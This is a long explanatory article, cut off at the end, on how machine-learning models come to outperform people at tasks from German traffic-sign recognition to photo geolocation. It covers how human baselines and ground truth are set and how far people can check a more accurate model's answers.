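# Machine-learning models that outperform people, from traffic signs to photo geolocation, and how well people can check them

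## How a model can be shown to do better than people

Machine-learning models give the right answer more often than people do on a number of tasks. An early case, from 2011, was naming traffic signs in small cropped photographs. A recent and disputed case is working out where a photograph was taken. It is hard to measure whether a model does better than people, because people usually supply the answers that count as correct. It is also hard to check such a model's work, because the person checking may be right less often than the model.

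Many of these tasks are classification tasks, in which a person or model gets an input, such as a photograph, and picks one answer from a fixed list. For example, the task may be to identify the type of a road sign or to decide whether a mole is a melanoma. Accuracy is the share of test cases answered correctly, so 95% accuracy means a 5% error rate. The answers used to score both people and models are called the ground truth.

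A neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a score for each possible answer. Developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with answers someone has given, and adjust the numbers step by step so that the scores move toward those answers. They then test it on examples they held back from training. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a user can ask the same model to name a sign, guess a country or spot a fake portrait.

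A human baseline is the measured score of people on the same task as the model. A model is called superhuman if it scored above a stated human baseline on a stated test. It may not outperform people on other tasks or under other conditions.

### Where the ground truth comes from

In a game, a model can be shown to do better than people by beating them. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, beat top human players, and nobody had to judge who was right about each move. In labelled tasks, however, researchers often treat human labels as the truth, and so assume from the start that people are better than any model trained on those labels, as Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) pointed out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. If one person labels a thousand photographs and her labels are treated as the truth, she scores 100% by definition, and no model can score higher. A model that disagrees with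 her about ten photographs scores 99%, even if she got all ten wrong.

Researchers can show that a model does better than people when whoever sets the ground truth is better placed to know the right answers than the people who take the test. Annotators may have privileged information, meaning information that the test-takers do not get. Those who labeled the German traffic-sign benchmark had a closer view of the signs. Experimenters can also make the test items themselves. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked people and models whether a face was a real photograph or an AI-generated one. They needed no expert to mark the answers, because they had taken the real faces from a public photograph collection and generated the fakes from them.

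Records and outcomes can also supply the answer. A GPS tag records where someone took a photograph, a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a biopsy mostly settles whether a patch of skin is cancerous. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* reviewed 15 studies of networks that diagnose a skin cancer from magnified photographs. Only two relied on examination of the tissue alone; the other 13 combined it with expert consensus or clinical follow-up. Those 13 therefore still involved human judgement, though it drew on much more information than a photograph.

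Where no record exists, several fallible people can pool their answers. Suppose three labellers choose between two answers for each picture, each labeller is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.135, so the majority is right 99.3% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, the jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as more voters are added.

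The labellers and the model can now be scored against the majority's answers. Each labeller is outvoted by the other two 4.75% of the time, so she scores 95.25%, even with her own vote counting toward the answer key. A model that is right 98% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, scores 97.3%, so it matches the key better than any of the people who wrote it.

A model that learns from people who are right 95% of the time could reach 98% partly because training on many people's answers can itself pool them to some extent. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to continue the records of human chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. Such a network in effect gives each possible next move a probability, roughly the share of players who would choose it. Picking moves in proportion to those probabilities reproduces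 the average player, including the blunders, and the paper proves that in a simplified setting this can never beat the best player in the data. Nearly always picking the most probable move, however, amounts to a majority vote. With this method, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, which the paper links to a lack of diversity in its data.

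In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a starker result with simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. However, the simulated experts' errors were random, and the researchers concede that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions.

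A majority vote is less accurate when labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose the three labellers are still right 95% of the time each, but 3% of the pictures fool all of them, perhaps because a shadow makes one sign look like another, and their other mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 96.9% of the time, not 99.3%. Worse, scoring a model against the majority's labels penalizes it for getting the misleading pictures right and rewards it for having learned the labellers' mistake.

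How much do real labellers share? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this for language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, that had 100 human labels each. The formula is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of voters, *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, and *n*_eff is the number of independent votes that the panel is worth. With no correlation every vote counts in full; with perfect correlation the whole panel is worth one vote. Ten human labels turned out to be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, on the assumption that the annotators are interchangeable. Nine language models were worth little more than two.

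Instead of voting, labellers can also discuss a case until they all agree, which is called adjudication. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that most specialists consider adjudication the best reference standard for grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In a group of three, discussion gives a lone grader who spotted something the chance to persuade the other two, but it can do little about a mistake that all three make.

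A model can also be shown to do better than people without a fully trustworthy answer key. If two equally accurate labellers agree on 81% of pictures, neither can be right more than 90% of the time, because they would then agree on more than 81%. This assumes that one being right does not make the other less likely to be right. Xu and colleagues generalised this reasoning to set an upper limit on the average labeller's accuracy, and used the model's agreement with the pooled labels as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower limit is above the labellers' upper limit, the model beats the average labeller. Several models for judging sentiment and for language inference passed this test. However, the model's lower limit holds only if, where the pooled labels are wrong, the model picks the true answer more often than the wrong ones. A model that has learned the labellers' shared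 mistakes may well not do so.

### Which people, and under what conditions

A model that outperforms people may beat the average person, the best individual or a panel of experts, and these are different achievements. The portrait study shows how much the comparison group matters. Its 1,667 adults averaged 85.2%, but people in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 87.1% in June 2026, above the overall adult average and statistically level with people in their twenties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, above the average of every age group.

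The best individual expert is harder to beat than the average one. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a network that outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists from German university hospitals at recognising melanoma. The network clearly beat the average dermatologist, but the other 21 did at least as well as it did. A panel can be harder still to beat, because the majority vote of independent experts is mathematically expected to be more accurate than the individual members.

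Researchers disagree on which human baseline to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the model. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and keeps the best attempt. The best attempt can come from a different person each time, so the baseline can be higher than any one expert's overall score. In practice, studies often use people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues criticise this practice in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

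The conditions people are tested under matter as much as which people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about images to people and to 20 vision-language models. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

Tools can make an even larger difference. V*, a benchmark in the same study, depends on small details in large images, and its published human accuracy is 98.95%. The study's participants, who could not zoom in, reached 60.6% at best. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different selections of questions and different answer formats, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole 38-point gap.

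People are also at a disadvantage when the images are unfamiliar to them. A network has often trained on many examples from the same collection as the test, while a participant may never have seen such images before. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) notes that models can also pick up accidental regularities shared by the training and test items, which people have no opportunity to learn. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this disadvantage by giving people and models the same four labelled practice portraits. People can also have the advantage, as with pictures of streets, because they bring a lifetime of experience to them.

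Small samples can also weaken a claim that a model outperforms people. In *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, a model reached an accuracy of 0.89 at telling one kind of skin tumour from melanoma, against an average of 0.77 for four pathologists, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found a claim of superhuman image classification that rested on a single human annotator. The number of questions can be small too. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks on which models overtook the human baseline. For one of the ten, Declerck and colleagues found that people had answered just 3% of the questions that the models had to answer. Workers on another of the tasks earned $3.60 an hour, which may have kept them from doing their best.

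Sometimes the ground truth is faulty. Even ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contains label errors. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement. The participants matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time, and they did worse than chance at distinguishing supportive remarks from unsupportive ones. A model that outscores people on that task has mainly shown that it agrees with whoever wrote the official answers.

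These problems are common. In 2025 Kevin Wei and co-authors reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of general-purpose AI models. Romero and colleagues, Wei among them, list the problems that such reviews have documented: small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and no report of statistical uncertainty. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports on benchmarks with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One report mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The studies behind those reports may have been careful, but readers can't tell. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, researchers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources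 they could use.

### Better on average, and right this time

A fair test with a sound ground truth shows whether a model is right more often than a stated group of people. The average score is of limited help in checking, which means deciding whether a particular answer is wrong. When Kim and colleagues reran their portrait test with different practice examples, the overall score of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, barely moved, but its answers on 29% of the portraits changed at least once. If a model calls a portrait real on one run and AI-generated on the next, one of the two answers has to be wrong, and the overall score cannot show which.

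A person who is less accurate than a model on average can still contribute. How much depends largely on error overlap, which is how often the person and the model get the same cases wrong. In the study by Kang and colleagues, each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the majority of unhurried viewers got wrong, including the 14 models that scored no higher than those viewers overall. A person may likewise be right about some of the cases that a more accurate model gets wrong.

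## Recognising traffic signs

In a 2011 contest, a group of neural networks identified German traffic signs in small photographs more accurately than the people who took the same test. The organisers measured human performance in two ways and examined the errors that people and the networks made. The results show in some detail how people and a more accurate model misread different images.

### The images and the answer key

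The contest used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen built from about 10 hours of video filmed by day from a car on German roads. The camera recorded each sign many times as the car approached, first as a few pixels and later as a large shape that the car's motion may blur. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues explain in *Man vs. Computer* that they kept 30 evenly spaced images of each sign. They left out signs with fewer than 30 images and sign types with fewer than nine examples. This left 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs, in 43 classes. They cropped each image to the sign and a narrow margin. The signs range in size from 15 by 15 pixels to 222 by 193 pixels.

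The final test used a quarter of the images (12,630). All 30 images of each physical sign went into either the training data or the test, so a model could not score well by memorising particular signs.

The annotators assigned the ground-truth labels using the full camera frames, which measure 1360 by 1024 pixels, while the test-takers saw only the crops. The full frames also showed the sign's surroundings. Anyone who follows a sign through the video can read it once the car is close and then give the earlier frames the same label, so a label can be correct even when nobody could read the sign from the crop alone.

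People labelled the test images, and at error rates below 1% even a few labelling mistakes would matter. One mislabelled sign could put 30 wrong labels into the test, or 0.24% of the total, which is as large as the accuracy gap between the winning entry and the best person.

### The committee of networks

The winning entry, from the Swiss AI research institute IDSIA, was a committee of 25 convolutional networks, which are neural networks that pass small filters across an image to detect patterns. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes how it works.

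The software first cuts away the margin and resizes the sign to a square of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives 6,912 numbers. Its first layer has 100 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter slides across the image and calculates how strongly the patch at each position matches a pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A 7-pixel filter fits into a 48-pixel row in 42 positions, so each filter produces a map of 42 by 42 values. The next layer keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the map to 21 by 21 and makes the exact position of the pattern less important.

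The network then repeats these two steps twice. It applies 150 filters to the first set of maps and 250 filters to the second, so that later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. After the last shrinking step, each map is a 3 by 3 grid of values. A layer of 300 units combines these values, and a final layer turns the result into 43 probabilities, one for each class of sign. Training sets the filters, along with the rest of the network's roughly 1.5 million adjustable numbers, so nobody has to specify the patterns in advance.

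During training, the software shifts, rotates and rescales each image by a small random amount every time it is used. The label stays correct, since a slightly tilted stop sign is still a stop sign, but the network rarely gets the same picture twice. This makes it harder for the network to memorise individual images and more likely to learn patterns that are still present after these changes.

The team also made four copies of every image, each with the contrast adjusted in a different way. They trained five networks on the original images and five on each adjusted set, starting each network from different random numbers. The committee names a sign by averaging the probabilities from all 25 networks and picking the class with the highest average.

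Averaging helps because the networks make partly different mistakes, which is also why a majority vote among labellers helps. The team measured the effect most clearly on handwritten digits, where 35 networks had an average error rate of 0.44% individually and 0.23% when combined. A single network trained on all the versions of the digits did worse, at 0.52%, so the gain came from combining networks and not simply from the additional images.

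### Two human baselines

In an earlier online round of the contest, people and the best networks were about level. The best entry scored 98.98% and people scored 98.81%, according to LeCun (2011) in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*. Thirty-six people named 350 images each, and the program moved on as soon as they clicked a button. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues acknowledge in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that several reported accidental clicks, so some of the human errors had nothing to do with eyesight.

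For the final, the organisers showed people each crop at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast. In one experiment, 32 people each named about 400 randomly chosen images, with every test image going to exactly one person. Together they got 98.84% right. This is a baseline for the average person, but individual scores are a poor measure of ability because someone with a low score may have received harder images.

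The organisers therefore ran another experiment with a single person. They gave eight candidates the same 500 practice images, chose the one who did best, and had that person identify the signs in all 12,630 test images over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%, compared with 99.46% for the committee.

The average person's error rate corresponds to about 147 errors on the whole test, while the best individual made about 99 and the committee made 68. Cireşan and colleagues report that people made twice as many errors as the committee. That is true of the average person, but the best individual made only about one and a half times as many.

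Stallkamp and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the committee's lead over the best individual could be due to chance. The test considers only the images that one of the two got right and the other got wrong. If both were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). However, the test assumes that the images are independent, when the 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each, and a sign that is hard to read in one image is often hard to read in the next. The committee's lead of 31 images is about what one sign contributes to the test. The evidence that the committee beats this person is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests. The committee's lead of about 79 images over the average person is more convincing.

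"Best individual" also means the best of eight people. Someone who is right 99% of the time makes about five mistakes in 500 images, so luck may have helped decide which candidate scored highest. A wider search might have found someone more accurate, and a panel voting on each image might have done better too. The person also had far less practice with such cropped images than the networks, which had trained on tens of thousands.

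No other entry in the final scored higher than either human baseline. The runner-up, also a convolutional network, scored 98.31%. A method that takes a vote among 500 decision trees scored 96.14%.

### Which signs people and networks misread

Stallkamp and colleagues also broke the results down by type of sign. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of sign | Committee | Best individual | Average person |
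|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 |
| Unique shapes | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

People do worst on speed-limit signs, which accounted for more than 70% of the best individual's errors. These signs differ only in the number, and a 3 and an 8 can look the same in a crop 20 pixels wide. Most of that person's other errors were on danger signs with similar symbols. For example, an exclamation mark can be mistaken for a traffic light, and a winding road for a leaping deer.

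Speed-limit signs make up about a third of the test, or roughly 4,200 images. At the rates in the table, the committee misread about 22 of them and the best individual about 71. That leaves about 46 errors for the committee and about 28 for the best individual on all the other signs. The committee's overall lead therefore came entirely from speed-limit signs.

The committee's errors include images that people find easy. One physical sign, a yellow diamond that gives drivers the right of way, accounts for more than 15% of the errors. The committee misread about half of the images of this sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared, whereas people recognise the sign by its shape. The committee also failed on a few signs partly hidden by reflections or graffiti, and on two that were off-centre because an annotator had marked their position inaccurately. The abstract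 of the team's journal paper, *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues), describes the system as insensitive to variations in contrast and illumination, but the errors on the overexposed diamond show that this insensitivity has limits.

Image size also affected accuracy. The best individual made no errors on images more than 45 pixels across, and the average person made none above 75 pixels. All the machine methods, including the committee, did somewhat worse on the largest images, perhaps because a nearby sign moves quickly across the frame and leaves a blurred or double image.

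A person who has only the same crop can therefore check the committee's answer only in some cases. A person who disagrees with the committee about a sign 80 pixels across is very probably right, but if the sign is a speed limit 20 pixels across, the committee is more likely to be right. Looking harder at the small crop will not show who is right. For that, the person needs what the annotators had, such as a frame from a second later, when the car is closer.

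The committee's probabilities help show which answers need checking. When Cireşan and colleagues set aside the 1% of images on which the committee was least confident, about 126 images, the error rate on the rest fell from 0.54% to 0.24%. More than half of the errors were among those 126 images. When they set aside 6.67%, or about 840 images, only one error remained. In over 80% of the errors, the committee's second choice was correct, so a checker would often only have to decide between two signs. However, the team worked out these cut-offs on the test images, so they may work less well on other roads. Some of the 126 images may also be too small for a person to read.

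### Other tests and other countries

Later models did better on the German test. The top entry on the official leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, is a convolutional network from Seville with 99.71%, or about 37 errors. The leaderboard's only human score is the average person's 98.84%, so an entry with 98.97% ranks above "Human Performance", although the best individual scored higher than that entry.

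The test images have also stayed the same since 2011, and developers who submit many versions of a method can end up fitting it to the test. Stallkamp and colleagues already had this problem in the online round, when a few participants posted so many results to the leaderboard that the organisers had to impose a limit.

Models score lower on a much broader test. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined existing collections from many countries with other images from the internet. Their dataset, TS-1M, has about 1.27 million images, including artificially altered copies, in 454 categories. They trained 19 models on it. CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, was the best at naming signs from the image alone, scoring 95.33% overall and 93.13% on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Another model, LLaVA, reached 96.98% after training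 that included written descriptions of each sign's meaning and typical setting.

An error rate of nearly 5% is almost nine times the committee's, but telling 454 categories apart is harder than telling 43 apart. Some of the errors may also be due to wrong labels, because the researchers' manual review of every category does not guarantee that every image is in the right one. They compared the models with each other but not with people, so the results do not show whether any model outperforms people on this broader task.

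Zhao and colleagues also tested models on an unfamiliar country by removing all German images from the training data and then running the models on the German benchmark. The best model scored 94.97%, well below both human baselines from 2011. The comparison is rough, because these models were trained on a different, longer list of categories. A driver from another country would presumably make more mistakes too. Still, the drop suggests that much of the committee's accuracy came from training on images from the same camera and roads as the test.

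The human advantage is larger when a sign contains several instructions. For *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) collected 195 complex Chinese signs and asked vision-language models to describe each one. One sign shows six lanes, with a lane for small vehicles and another for buses at certain hours. Human judges accepted a description only if every element was right. The best model without special training described 68% of the signs correctly. After training on 726 annotated signs, a much smaller model reached 80%. The study has no human baseline, and its models date from around 2025, so newer ones may do better. Unlike the German test, these signs require the model to work out which arrow, time or vehicle belongs to which lane.

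A model can also be good at naming signs but poor at interpreting other parts of a scene. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, tested models small enough to run on a car's own computer. In simulated scenes with signs 10 to 50 metres away, the best model named 86.4% of the signs correctly and 23 people named 82.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In real photographs, the same model correctly judged whether a person was walking left or right only 51.6% of the time, which is close to guessing, while people were right 92% of the time.

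Larger models have shown a similar gap. In *OmniTraffic* (2026), a test of reasoning about junctions, lanes and signals, Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 72.4%, while ten people without special expertise scored 92.9%.

None of these tests includes signs that someone has altered to deceive a machine. Researchers have shown that a few stickers or a printed pattern can make a network misread a sign that people still read easily. An attacker can calculate which small changes to the image move the network's probabilities furthest towards a wrong answer, and then reproduce those changes on the sign. Ordinary damage may also cause networks to misread signs. In the online round of the German contest, stickers and spray paint often covered parts of the blue signs that stand close to the ground. People named 99.7% of blue signs correctly and the two best networks about 98%, although the damage was probably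 not the only reason for the difference.

High accuracy on ordinary signs gives little protection against such an attack, because the attacker picks changes that the network handles badly. A person would probably catch this kind of error, but only if they were looking at the sign.

### Speed limits in cars

Since 2024 the European Union has required new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which displays the current speed limit and alerts the driver when it changes. It uses a camera that reads signs, satellite navigation with a digital map, or both. To win approval, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a 250-mile test drive, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. It must also show a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

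In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles. It measured the share of the distance for which each car displayed the correct speed limit, as the EU does, and how often the display was correct after the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the figures for all three cars.

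| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars pass the EU's distance requirement, but the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of speed limit. The two measures differ so much because a car can be right for miles while the limit stays the same. On a 100-mile drive with 100 changes of limit, a car that misses 25 of them and shows the wrong limit for 0.3 miles each time is still right for 92.5% of the distance.

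These figures and the committee's 0.54% measure different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that cars read signs far worse than networks did in 2011. In the German test, someone had already found each sign and cropped the image to it. A car has to find the sign itself, and it can read the sign correctly but still display the wrong limit because the sign applies to a side road or only to lorries. When no sign is in view, the car may depend on an out-of-date map.

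Thatcham's published figures do not separate these causes, but Yousif Al-Ani, who leads its work on driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with electronic LED signs. The countryside errors came from the map, while the LED errors probably came from reading the sign.

The cars also displayed limits that do not legally exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100mph. The camera could have correctly read a low number from a sign on private land, such as a car park, that did not apply to the road. A limit of 100mph is more likely to be a misreading or a fault in the data. Software could reject such a number without knowing the true limit, which Auto Express mentions as a possible improvement. This check would not catch a car showing 40 instead of 30, because both are legal limits.

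The size of the errors matters as well as their number. According to Al-Ani, the Tesla's errors were usually 10mph, while the BMW made the fewest errors but much larger ones. Large errors are more dangerous if the car also adjusts its speed to the displayed limit, because a false reading can then make it brake or accelerate sharply.

Thatcham's results do not include a human baseline, so they do not show whether the systems notice more speed limit changes than drivers, who also miss signs. A driver who has seen the sign can easily check the display, because a roadside sign is much easier to read than a 20-pixel crop. Drivers who have missed the sign need the system most, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

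Thatcham wants regulators to count correct changes of limit as well as distance. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has moved in that direction. Until 2025 it checked these systems on a 100 km route, according to its *On-road driving*. A draft of its newer rules, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), proposed a drive of at least 2,000 km across several countries, with points for systems that are right for more than 80% of the distance and at more than 80% of events. On Thatcham's figures, the BMW and the Tesla would pass the event threshold and the MG would not. The draft's thresholds assume perfect ground truth, so the testers would need to know the correct limit along the whole route.

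## Telling where a photograph was taken

Researchers measure the distance between a model's guess about where a photograph was taken and the true place, because a guess can be wrong by 100 metres or by 10,000 km. They often report the median distance error, meaning that half of the guesses are at least that close to the true place. By contrast, a network that names German traffic signs picks one of 43 classes, so its answer is either right or wrong.

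Most human baselines for this task come from GeoGuessr, an online game. Players see a spot in Google Street View, a worldwide collection of roadside panoramas, and mark on a map where they think it is. They look at the language on signs, the plants, the buildings and the side of the road people drive on. Serious players also memorise finer details. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, told Willison (2025) that he keeps hundreds of flashcards on things like road lines, power poles and bollards.

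### From matching photographs to classifying them

The first modern system to cover the whole planet was im2gps (2008). Its developers, James Hays and Alexei Efros, collected 6.5 million photographs with known locations from the photo-sharing site Flickr and computed six numerical summaries of each one's overall appearance. Given a new photograph, im2gps found the closest match in the collection and returned that match's location. The method works best for places that many people have photographed, such as the Eiffel Tower. On 237 test photographs, im2gps came within 25 km of the correct location about 12% of the time and within 750 km about 23% of the time.

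In *PlaNet*, Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) treated the task as classification. They divided the globe into cells, kept splitting any that held more than 10,000 photographs, and then dropped those with fewer than 50. This left 26,263 cells, which are small in cities and large in the countryside. They trained a convolutional network on 91 million photographs to estimate the probability that a photograph was taken in each cell. The predicted location is the centre of the most probable cell.

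An advantage of this method is that its output can represent uncertainty. For a photograph of a fjord, PlaNet split the probability between Norway and New Zealand, which a network that outputs a single latitude and longitude has no natural way to do.

PlaNet came within 750 km on 53.6% of the im2gps test photographs, compared with 35.4% for an improved version of im2gps, though PlaNet had learned from 14 times as many photographs. Its advantage was in ordinary scenes, such as city scenes without a landmark, where its median error was 213 km, compared with 3,375 km for im2gps. For famous buildings, im2gps's matching was slightly better (61 km against 75 km), because PlaNet can only guess the centre of a cell even when it has recognised the building.

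### How PIGEON works

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that combines classification with matching. The researchers built it at Stanford for the game GeoGuessr and trained it on 100,000 of the game's locations, with four images of each covering a 360-degree view. They started from CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, and trained it further on captions about each place's region, climate and which side of the road people drive on.

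PIGEON divides the world into 2,203 cells whose borders mostly follow country and district borders. Road markings and street signs often change at a border, so photos from a cell within one country look more alike than photos from a square that straddles two. If a district has too many training images for one cell, the software splits it around clusters of images.

The training also takes distance into account. PlaNet's training treated a guess in the neighbouring cell as just as wrong as a guess on another continent. In PIGEON's training, each cell has a target value:

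*y* = exp(−(*d* − *d*₀) / 75)

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres from the true place to the centre of the cell, and *d*₀ is the distance from the true place to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell gets a target of 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02. Training minimises the sum of −*y* log *p* over all cells, where *p* is the probability the network gives to a cell. This rewards the network for putting some probability on nearby cells but gives almost no reward for putting it on distant ones.

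In the last step, PIGEON compares the new images with clusters of training images in each of the five most probable cells. It picks one of the best-matching clusters based on both its similarity to the new images and the probability of its cell, then returns the location of the most similar training example in that cluster. This step raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%.

On 5,000 Street View locations held back from training, PIGEON identified the right country 92% of the time and had a median error of 44 km. In the most densely populated fifth of locations, the median error was below 10 km. Of the changes the team tested, using four images of each location instead of one helped most, reducing an earlier version's median error from 131 km to 61 km.

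### General vision-language models

Developers train general vision-language models on large amounts of text and images, not specifically to find places. These models can connect what is visible in a photograph with facts they learned elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives the example of a pub called the Stag's Head, which the company's Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Two other Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, wrongly focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 then guessed Wellington, and Opus 5 guessed Melbourne.

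Some of these models can also use tools. Tests differ in whether they let a model search the web, zoom in or move along the street, so two tests of the same model can measure quite different abilities.

### The GeoGuessr score

GeoGuessr gives each guess between 0 and 5,000 points. The company does not publish its formula, but players and researchers have worked it out from results:

*S*(*d*) = 5000 · exp(−10*d* / *D*)

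Here *d* is the error in kilometres, and *D* is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle of latitude and longitude that contains the map. For the world map, *D* is about 14,917 km. An error of 70 km gives 5000 × exp(−0.047), or about 4,770 points, and an error of 207 km gives 5000 × exp(−0.139), or about 4,350. The score halves with every additional 1,034 km of error.

Making a close guess more precise barely raises the score. Cutting an error from 10 km to 5 km adds 17 points, while cutting it from 2,000 km to 1,000 km adds about 1,250. A player's average therefore depends mostly on avoiding guesses in the wrong part of the world.

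### Contests from 2016 to 2025

Weyand and colleagues had PlaNet play GeoGuessr against ten well-travelled people, each of whom played five rounds. PlaNet worked from a single screenshot, so the researchers did not let the people turn the camera or zoom in. PlaNet won 28 of the 50 rounds. Its median error was 1,132 km, compared with 2,321 km for the people.

The evidence for the researchers' claim that PlaNet was superhuman is weak. PlaNet won 28 of 50 rounds, and it would win at least that many about 24% of the time if both sides were equally good. The difference in median error is more impressive, and PlaNet came within 750 km in 17 rounds, compared with 11 for the people. But the human players were well travelled, which does not necessarily make them good at the game, and they had to play without one of its basic controls.

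Haas and colleagues tested PIGEON against much stronger opponents, entering it in 458 GeoGuessr matches against ranked players who did not know they were playing a machine. Its errors were smaller than those of players at every level, including the Champion Division, the top 0.01%, although its opponents could move along the street and it had only four images.

The players may have been short of time, however. A program can guess quickly, and once one side has guessed, the other may have as little as 15 seconds left. Some locations were also close to places in PIGEON's training data, but only 1.8% of all locations were within 100 metres of one, and top players have seen many of the game's locations before too.

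The team then challenged one of the world's best professional players, and PIGEON won all six games. If the two had been evenly matched, PIGEON would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. This is good evidence that PIGEON was better than that player under those conditions, but it doesn't show that PIGEON is better than professionals in general.

In April 2025 Patterson, whose rating put him just below the Champion Division, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge* gives the totals as 23,179 points for o3 and 22,054 for Patterson. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 was closer in only two rounds. It won on points because those two guesses were much better than Patterson's, so a single different round could have reversed the result.

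The model also searched the web in two rounds, though Patterson thought this mattered in only one. He let other people try the same images, and a few beat o3's score.

Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image file to check whether o3 was just reading the location data stored there. o3 detected that the coordinates pointed to Bangkok while the picture showed coffee country in the Andes. After about 20 rounds in all, Patterson judged o3 to be at his own level or better, according to remarks quoted in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025). He mostly took less than two minutes per guess, while o3 often took more than four.

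### Three tests from 2026

Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues compared six models with six volunteers who had beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr in *GeoAgent* (August 2026). The test has 1,200 Street View locations, each within two miles of the centre of one of 100 cities. Models could turn, look up and down, and move forward, with at most eight actions per location. The volunteers used the same interface and completed 380 rounds.

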